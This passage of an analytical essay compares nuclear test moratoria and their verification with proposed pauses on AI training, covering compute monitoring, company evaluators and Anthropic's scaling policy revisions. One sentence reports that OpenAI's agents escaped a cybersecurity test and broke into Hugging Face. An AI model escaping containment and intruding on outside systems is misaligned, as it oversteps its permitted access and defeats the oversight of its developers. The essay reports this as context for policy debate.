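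That summer the two governments finally exchanged technical data on their test sites, and each measured an explosion at the other's site. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, a version of the shock-wave method that the treaty later allowed. It uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. In the Nevada experiment, according to The Washington Post, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. The difference does not necessarily mean that CORRTEX failed, because its expected error was about 30%. A mistake of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so even measurements taken beside the explosion could be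 disputed.

The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests, and a Soviet journal published the yields of many others. For four of the published tests, measurements from Norway matched the stated yields to within 30%, the accuracy that officials claimed for CORRTEX. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. It never fully withdrew the charge. Independent seismologists could not use the five yields because the US government refused to release them, even though Moscow had agreed to their release.

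The Soviet Union probably kept the limit, perhaps with a few slight breaches. A handful of explosions of known yield gave better evidence of this than a decade of measuring explosions of unknown yield. Before it had that evidence, the American government treated the Soviet Union as a likely violator.

### The signal from Lop Nur

China has signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests but has not ratified it. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concern.

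On February 17, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and said China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. He would not say whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

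The CTBTO (2026), an international organisation, runs the monitoring network for the test ban treaty. The network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. The CTBTO first said that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. After Yeaw's speech, it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, in the area at the time Yeaw gave. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not tell from those data alone what had caused them.

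NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, also found a small signal. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The size of the event is just as uncertain. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that a magnitude of 2.75 might mean tens of tons, or might mean hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had muffled the explosion. The published formulas give a similar spread, though they come mostly from much larger tests. For an ordinary explosion, the Kazakhstan formula gives about 5 tons and the Nevada formula about 36 tons.

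Decoupling, which reduces an explosion's apparent yield, widens the range. Liang cites a record 70-fold reduction in a salt dome and an expected 20- to 40-fold reduction in hard rock. China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. With a 40-fold reduction, the Nevada estimate would rise from 36 tons to about 1,400 tons. The same faint signal, if it came from an explosion, could therefore have come from one of 5 tons or one nearly 300 times larger.

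In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020. They saw no significant activity or changes, but a tunnel test need not leave marks on the surface, and China could have used another part of the site. They concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the American claim.

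A faint signal is hard to interpret because a secret test of a few tons would be one small event among many. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of monitoring data from the region, looking for signals that resembled those of past events. The software found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22, though no analyst had yet reviewed them. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry.

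China called the allegation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Yeaw did link the allegation to US testing, saying the United States would return to testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The test ban treaty provides ways to investigate a disputed event, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it.

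The public evidence is too weak to show whether China kept its promise. If outsiders can check a testing halt only from a distance, it works more like a cap on yield, at around 500 tons for an ordinary explosion and higher for a muffled one. Kitov thinks a country could hide a test of about a kiloton in a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, although escaping gas might reveal it. That is less than a hundredth of the 150-kiloton limit. A test of a few hundred tons could help China improve its fission weapons, but it would not show that a new thermonuclear warhead works at anything near full yield.

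The United States is trying to get better at detecting such tests. In September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

### What outsiders can see of AI training

Remote observers can use a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply to estimate how many chips it could run. Chip sales provide another rough count, though smuggling and renting make it hard to know which company is using which chips.

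If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. At a third of their rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations a day and pass California's 10^26-operation threshold in about five weeks.

The observer still would not know what the operations were for, and might reasonably guess that a single training run used anywhere from a tenth of the site to all of it for one to six months. Even if the observer knew the exact number and speed of the chips, the highest estimate of the run's size would be 60 times the lowest. By comparison, the factor-of-two uncertainty that caused so much trouble over Soviet nuclear tests covers only a fourfold range, from 75 to 300 kilotons.

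Outsiders cannot see when a training run starts. When Anthropic postponed its next large training run, it could keep the chips running for smaller projects or for customers. Satellite images would show a busy data centre whether or not the company kept its word. A developer can also pause a run, divide it between sites or describe it as an experiment, whereas a nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once and in one place.

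Outsiders can test a model after its release, but by then training is over, and a developer may not release its strongest models. Outsiders also cannot infer from a model's ability how much compute went into it, as GPT-5 showed. They would find it even harder to check compliance with a ceiling on log-perplexity, because they cannot run an unreleased model.

Remote monitoring is more useful for ruling out violations by small developers. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 9,500 H100s for a year, which would draw about 13 megawatts. A company with far fewer chips, and no access to anyone else's, could not break a cap at that level within the year. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the power threshold would have to fall over time. This test cannot clear the leading developers, whose promises matter most, because they have far more computing power than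 such a run needs.

### Evaluators inside the company

People inside a company can learn things that satellite images don't show. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

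An evaluator with this kind of access could check some promises fairly well. If a company promises not to start a large training run before January, the evaluator could look at the company's chip schedule and ask the engineers what they are working on. Many employees would know if the run had begun, so the company would have trouble hiding it. If the evaluator can then publish without the company's approval, outsiders no longer depend on the company's word alone. In the repeated game between two developers, noticing one violation in nine was enough to deter a rival that cared a good deal about the future. A few well-placed insiders might notice a broken start date that often.

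A compute ceiling is harder to check, even with inside access. The evaluator would need complete records from every data centre the company uses, including rented ones. The company and the evaluator would also have to agree on what counts toward the total, for example whether to include failed runs or the compute a stronger model used to produce training data. The evaluator could check a limit on log-perplexity by measuring it directly, but only with access to the model and to suitable text that the developer had not trained it on.

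The evaluators specialize mainly in testing models' capabilities and safety, which is different from auditing computing records. Six people also cannot follow everything in a large company, and they can check a cap only if their agreement lets them see the relevant records. Companies often treat the size and timing of a training run as trade secrets, so these details might be redacted. Evaluators could then report that the company had kept its promise without publishing the figures behind that judgment.

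A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them, perhaps just when it wants to drop the cap. The Soviet Union could not shut off seismometers in Norway. If a company ended access abruptly, outsiders would at least know that something had changed.

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell either company what Chinese developers are doing, and their redacted reports are unlikely to convince the Chinese government that an American company has slowed down.

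## Whether rivals answered restraint with restraint

A government that can see its rival has stopped testing still has to decide whether to stop too. Apart from Kennedy's steps in 1963, four periods since 1958 show how governments made that choice.

| Offer | Cost to the party making it | Rival's answer | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Low, straight after a large test series | More American and British tests, then a joint halt | About six months alone, then nearly three years jointly |
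| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low, because the country had nuclear weapons | A treaty in 1972 and a larger secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | Higher, in the middle of an active test programme | American refusal | 19 months |
| Soviet test halt, October 1991 | Low, after the loss of the main test site | French halt after six months, American halt after a year | Still in force in Russia |
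| French test halt, April 1992 | Moderate, because designers still wanted tests | American halt later that year | Just over three years |
| American test halt, October 1992 | Fairly low, after more than 1,000 tests | Longer Russian halt, but Chinese tests until 1996 | Still in force |

### The joint halt of 1958

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). President Eisenhower understood the tactic. In 1954 he had told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could embarrass the Russians. But his administration was divided, and the United States kept testing through the spring and summer.

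Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Talks on a treaty would begin on October 31. All three countries tested again in September and October, ending the Soviet Union's own halt after about six months. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November, after the talks opened, but Eisenhower kept his promise.

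Nobody built the 170 posts. Once Eisenhower's promise expired at the end of 1959, each side was free to test, and the halt depended on what each expected the other to do.

American intelligence analysts concluded in the State Department's *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, an estimate from the time of the halt, that Soviet leaders already had enough kinds of warhead for their basic needs. They also judged that more tests by both sides were unlikely to change the balance of power and that a halt brought political gains. They therefore expected the Soviet Union not to resume testing unless the United States did. But they warned that this could change if the talks dragged on and new weapons created a need for tests. Moscow would then probably resume and blame a Western power.

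The analysts were right about the danger. Washington and Moscow came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but relations soured after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1. The Soviet military pressed Khrushchev to resume testing, as the Pentagon pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy. Khrushchev gave way first and resumed tests on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. His government cited French tests and Western threats. The analysts had listed weapons above eight megatons among those that Soviet designers might want to test, and in October the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba, a weapon of that size class.

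Kennedy answered the Soviet tests with underground tests within about two weeks, but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Inspection was the main obstacle to making the halt permanent. In the early 1960s American negotiators usually asked for 20 inspections a year and later thought eight to ten would be enough, while the Soviet Union would accept about three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Khrushchev's concern illustrates the trade-off between reassurance and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

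The Soviet announcement did draw a response, but it took seven months and required a conference on detection. Both leaders already saw some advantage in stopping, which helped. The halt ended when one of them came to value testing more, which did not require a violation by the other side.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He did not wait for any other country to promise the same. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

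The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons would be reliable, and the country could still threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The advisers also feared that further American work on biological weapons would show poorer countries how to kill large numbers of people cheaply.

In public, the Soviet Union responded with restraint of its own. In 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty on biological weapons also cover chemical weapons. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections.

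The Soviet government secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after a senior scientist defected and described it to British intelligence.

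The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since the 1920s, so Nixon's decision did not start this work. The expansion also had a strong domestic cause. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because Stalin's government had suppressed genetics, and military money offered biologists a way to catch up. In the early 1970s leading biologists told the Soviet leadership that gene splicing could produce new weapons.

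American restraint may still have encouraged the Soviet programme, because a secret arsenal would give the Soviet Union something its main rival lacked. A treaty without inspectors also made cheating less risky. But many Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped, so they probably did not think they were exploiting a rival's restraint. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American programme had continued in secret. The FBI had been feeding Soviet intelligence false reports about American weapons research, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that some of them suggested a secret biological programme.

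In 1971 Nixon gave visible evidence that the United States was giving up biological weapons when he turned part of its main weapons laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research. But a visitor to the converted laboratory could not rule out a weapons laboratory elsewhere. The United States kept its promise but got little credit for it in Moscow. Iraq later got similarly little credit in Washington when it gave up its own weapons.

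If the United States had kept its biological weapons programme, Soviet leaders would have had the same ambitious biologists and a clearer reason to fund them. The renunciation therefore looks more like a failure to prevent the Soviet expansion than a cause of it. The expansion also shows that a rival may sign a ban and still not restrain itself, which supports the fear that only one side will keep to a limit. The harm to the United States was limited, however, because its nuclear weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

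### Gorbachev's nineteen months

The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the Reagan administration opposed any further restriction on testing as contrary to the national interest, so even an honest Soviet halt gave it no reason to stop.

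Gorbachev renewed the offer through 1986, but Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Von Hippel (2019) writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the halt had a substantial effect on Western public opinion, but that pressure from the Soviet military then forced Gorbachev to end it.

The nearly equal Soviet and American totals for 1984 to 1987 (61 and 62) suggest that Soviet designers made up for the halt by testing more at other times. But the Soviet Union usually tested more often than the United States. In the other years between 1976 and 1990 it averaged about 21 explosions a year. At that rate:

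Expected in four years: 4 × 21 = 84

Expected during the 19-month halt: 21 × 19 ÷ 12 ≈ 33

Actual shortfall: 84 − 61 = 23

By this estimate, Soviet designers made up about ten of the 33 missing explosions before or after the halt. The other 23 did not take place in those four years. The estimate of ten may be too high, because testing had almost stopped by 1990, which lowers the average. The halt probably slowed the Soviet programme somewhat, while the American programme continued as before.

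A unilateral halt can influence a rival's legislature even when it does not persuade the executive. Gorbachev's offer may have had this effect after a delay. Democrats in Congress spent the following years pressing the Reagan and Bush administrations to stop testing if other countries, especially Russia, did.

### The halts of 1991 and 1992

Gorbachev declared another halt to testing, for one year, on October 5, 1991. He had much less to lose this time, because the last Soviet test had taken place almost a year earlier, in October 1990. In 1989 two underground tests in Kazakhstan had leaked radioactivity and set off a protest movement, whose leader won a seat in the Soviet parliament. The Kazakh government closed its test site in August 1991. Moscow had planned to move testing to the Arctic, but Yeltsin had campaigned for the Russian presidency partly on opposition to tests there.

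Yeltsin inherited the testing moratorium when he took over the government, but in February 1992 he quietly ordered preparations for two to four Arctic tests in case it ended.

France, which had been one of the strongest opponents of a test ban, was the first to respond. On April 8, 1992, it suspended its tests and urged the United States to follow. The decision apparently surprised President François Mitterrand's military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). Two weeks earlier, his Socialist party had done badly in regional elections and green parties had done well.

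President George H. W. Bush refused to halt American testing, and the United States conducted an underground test within days of his June 1992 summit with Yeltsin. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Yeltsin, whose country could hardly afford tests, had told congressional leaders he was disappointed. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney argued that an American halt would not discourage Iraq or North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons. In July, Bush tried to head off action by Congress by promising no more than six tests a year.

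The Senate voted 68 to 26 for a halt to nuclear testing on August 3, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 safety and reliability tests before September 1996, when testing would end for good unless another country was still testing. George Mitchell, one of the law's sponsors, argued that a halt would help Yeltsin against "the military men who would resurrect the Russian nuclear arsenal", as the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported.

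Bush very reluctantly signed the law halting American nuclear tests until the middle of 1993. On October 13, 1992, the Russian defence minister said that if Russia tested again, it would not be before then. This is one of the clearest cases of a government matching a rival's restraint.

President Clinton had to decide in 1993 whether to use the 15 permitted tests. The weapons laboratories and Britain wanted to conduct all of them. Von Hippel, a physicist who attended a meeting about the plan, recalls that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was not convinced. The director of one laboratory, Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured more tests, but Clinton sided with O'Leary.

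In July Clinton extended the halt by 15 months. Yeltsin promised to keep Russia's freeze as long as the other nuclear powers kept theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. Clinton warned that if another country tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them.

China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations but did not resume testing. France broke its own halt in 1995 for a last series of tests, and China kept testing until July 1996, but the United States and Russia did not resume. If they had followed strict tit-for-tat, the halt would have ended in its first year.

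### Why the present halt has lasted

The treaty meant to replace these promises opened for signature in September 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the large nuclear powers have not announced a test since the treaty opened.

American domestic politics is part of the explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s the weapons laboratories lobbied against halts that threatened their budgets. After 1993 the White House guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year and let the laboratories largely decide how to spend it. Livermore got a $3.5 billion laser facility that helped secure its future. Von Hippel found that by 2019 annual spending was well above Cold War levels, even though the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80%. The government had in effect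 paid the people most likely to oppose the halt. People who expect caps to last because test crews find other jobs did not predict that the halt would survive with the laboratories intact.

The United States also has more to lose from a return to testing than its rivals, because it has the largest collection of test data and some of the best computers for using it. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could use their own tests to catch up. This reason for restraint does not apply to China, which might learn more from each new test. But China would have to expect American and Russian tests in return.

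Everyone can easily recognise a complete halt to large tests, as Schelling had argued they should be able to. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contributes a monitoring network and an agreed text, even though it is not in force. The Arms Control Association, in *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, credits it with establishing a de facto halt. The halt is therefore stronger than a set of separate promises, but its survival for about 30 years is still the best evidence that rivals can reciprocate restraint without inspectors.

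### Testing "on an equal basis"

In late October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing. It was not clear what he had ordered. As Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Energy Department is responsible for warhead tests, and some people thought he meant missile flights. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify the order.

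Russia replied that it would test only if Washington did so first, AP reported. It had already withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, saying it wanted to mirror the American position. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, warned in April 2026 that any test could start a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped".

The United States says it will only match other countries' tests, and Russia says it will not test first. These positions will keep both from testing only if each government can tell what the others have done, and the American allegation of a Chinese test at Lop Nur remains unproven. If the United States tested to match it, Russia would see the United States as having gone first and would feel free to respond.

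A mistaken accusation could therefore end a halt that everyone was keeping. Suppose that the chance of a false alarm were 3% a year, and that governments always acted on it. The chance of the halt ending by mistake within ten years would be:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

American officials have raised public concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, but the United States has not resumed nuclear tests. A stated policy of matching rivals makes such restraint harder to defend at home.

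The halt was still in place in mid-November 2026, though Russian officials sounded less sure it would last. In September, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that American policy had put the voluntary moratorium itself in question. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged all nuclear powers in November to keep strictly to their moratoriums. He also said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, and that Russia would respond to any with proportionate countermeasures.

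A few days later Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention testing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the statement gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

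New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily observe the treaty's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept, because it is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. This would therefore be another cap that one party could keep without changing its plans. The council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

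### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it.

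No leading developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but was extending GPT-4 in other ways. Google announced in May that it was already training its next model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company in July.

None of these companies released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, so someone who watched only the releases might have thought the industry had complied. Also, nobody outside OpenAI could measure the limit set in the letter, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

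Governments responded with measures that set no ceiling. In July 2023 seven American companies gave the White House voluntary promises on testing and security, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. He thought the models had become a rich source of evidence by 2026. If he is right, a cap can come too early to be useful, though people who signed the letter might answer that governments and companies could have used the time to prepare.

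### What AI companies endorsed in September 2026

The 2026 calls for restraint came from inside the industry and followed real incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August it said it had temporarily slowed the growth of its models. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic scientist, resigned with a public warning, and Amodei published his first essay four days later.

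Several rivals supported him within days, but their endorsements covered different things, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, sets out.

| Who responded | What he supported | Limit on his own company's training |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress and outside evaluators with employee-like access | Some, since OpenAI had already slowed down |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Amodei's essay in general, and rivals testing each other's models before release | None mentioned |
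| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body that would test models and might later coordinate a slowdown | None mentioned |

Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to act on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

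In the clearest case of one company matching another, Anthropic decided to admit evaluators, Altman called the decision a "great idea", and OpenAI did the same two months later. The step was easy to recognise and did not require either company to train less. It supports Amodei's claim that good practices spread, but is little evidence of whether rivals would copy a compute cap. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that until companies make firm, public commitments, they will control how independent the evaluators are.

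In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Neither Schelling nor Osgood considered this kind of pressure on rivals through recruitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also argues that by building stronger models to keep its influence, Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race as well as a safer one.

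Google continued its releases, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The releases do not show that Google ignored the calls for restraint, because it may have finished most of the training before September. The timing and size of its next large training run would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot see either.

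Some critics distrusted the offer itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was proposing a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Competitors had a similar reason to distrust the Soviet halt of 1958, which came just after a large series of tests. A leader that slows down alone gives up more than a follower would, but it gains if everyone stops where they are.

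### Washington's objections

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and on September 14 he called the fears about AI "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he said this in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks. Trump later insisted that he was not playing down the risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

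David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from new ones. He also argued for unilateral restraint, writing that a company whose unreleased models are frightening enough should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that companies would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so caution was in their own interest. This advice suits a company that fears harm from its own models, but it does not solve the problem Amodei was asking the government to address, which was the fear of what a rival will build.

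Congress was divided over the question. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reported that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson thought hasty rules might help China but wanted to meet the companies and agree on safeguards. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate action, and California Democrat Ro Khanna wanted a complete pause on self-improving AI.

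The White House did take two smaller steps, though neither limits how fast anyone trains AI models. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also says a later document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, recommends measures similar to Anthropic's evaluators for the whole industry.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked Congress for legal limits. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some objectors wanted stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

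### The Chinese response

In his first essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. He proposed several possible agreements, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought most feasible, through a speed limit on self-improving AI, to a general pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

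The Chinese government responded mainly to the chip controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation could look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its computing power.

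Osgood warned that a rival will take a single concession for a trick, and this offer came with an open attempt to keep China behind. Amodei combines the two because, he argues, American companies can risk slowing down only while they have a lead. But the better the controls protect that lead, the less China gains by agreeing to a slowdown that would preserve it. In the nuclear halts that lasted, Russia and the United States could each stop without accepting a permanent disadvantage.

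China has its own reasons for caution. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the declaration they signed with Putin does not mention AI.

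## What AI companies' limits on themselves have done

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to promise to pause training under certain conditions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Each company wrote its own conditions, judged whether it had met them, and could change the wording. Almost three years after the first promise, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some training. In 2026, managers mostly decided to pause after a security failure or before a step they considered risky, rather than because a promised condition had been met.

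### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 sorted models into safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed stronger protection against theft and misuse than a harmless one. Anthropic promised to stop training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the next level required. The limit rose whenever the company finished more safety work, rather than staying at a fixed number.

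Compute only determined when Anthropic had to test its models. It had to check a model for dangerous abilities each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Anthropic could loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 but kept a narrower promise. It would pause a training run if the new model matched the capability of an existing model whose required security was not yet ready. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic had also finished one set of tests three days late under the old schedule, a trivial breach that outsiders learned of only because the company disclosed it.

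The 2024 version also tied Anthropic's safeguards to its rivals' conduct. If another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its extra contribution to the risk would then be small. This reasoning assumes that one developer is enough to create the full danger. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

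The policy met its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of protection. It released the model with those safeguards. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by some insiders who already had access to the systems that process a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Anthropic therefore complied without pausing, both by doing the safety work and by narrowing the standard it had to meet.

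In February 2026 Anthropic removed the clause that required it to pause or delay training when its controls were inadequate for a model's abilities, Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic replaced the clause with a weaker promise to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only until it loses that lead. The company also promised regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to read than earlier versions of the policy did.

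A company that promises to slow down only by as much as its lead gives up at most that lead, which Amodei puts at a few months over other American companies. The promise also lapses in a close race, which is when safety is lowest in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". He regretted the change because, by Anthropic's account, the earlier promises had been good for safety. The company had acted as if breaking them would harm it, even though it was free to break them.

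Some early supporters of such policies say they never expected a policy to make one company pause alone. They hoped conditional promises would build agreement that governments could turn into law, and the policies generally included escape clauses. California has partly turned such promises into law. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, but it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework beside its voluntary policy, so a promise made only in the voluntary policy may have no legal force.

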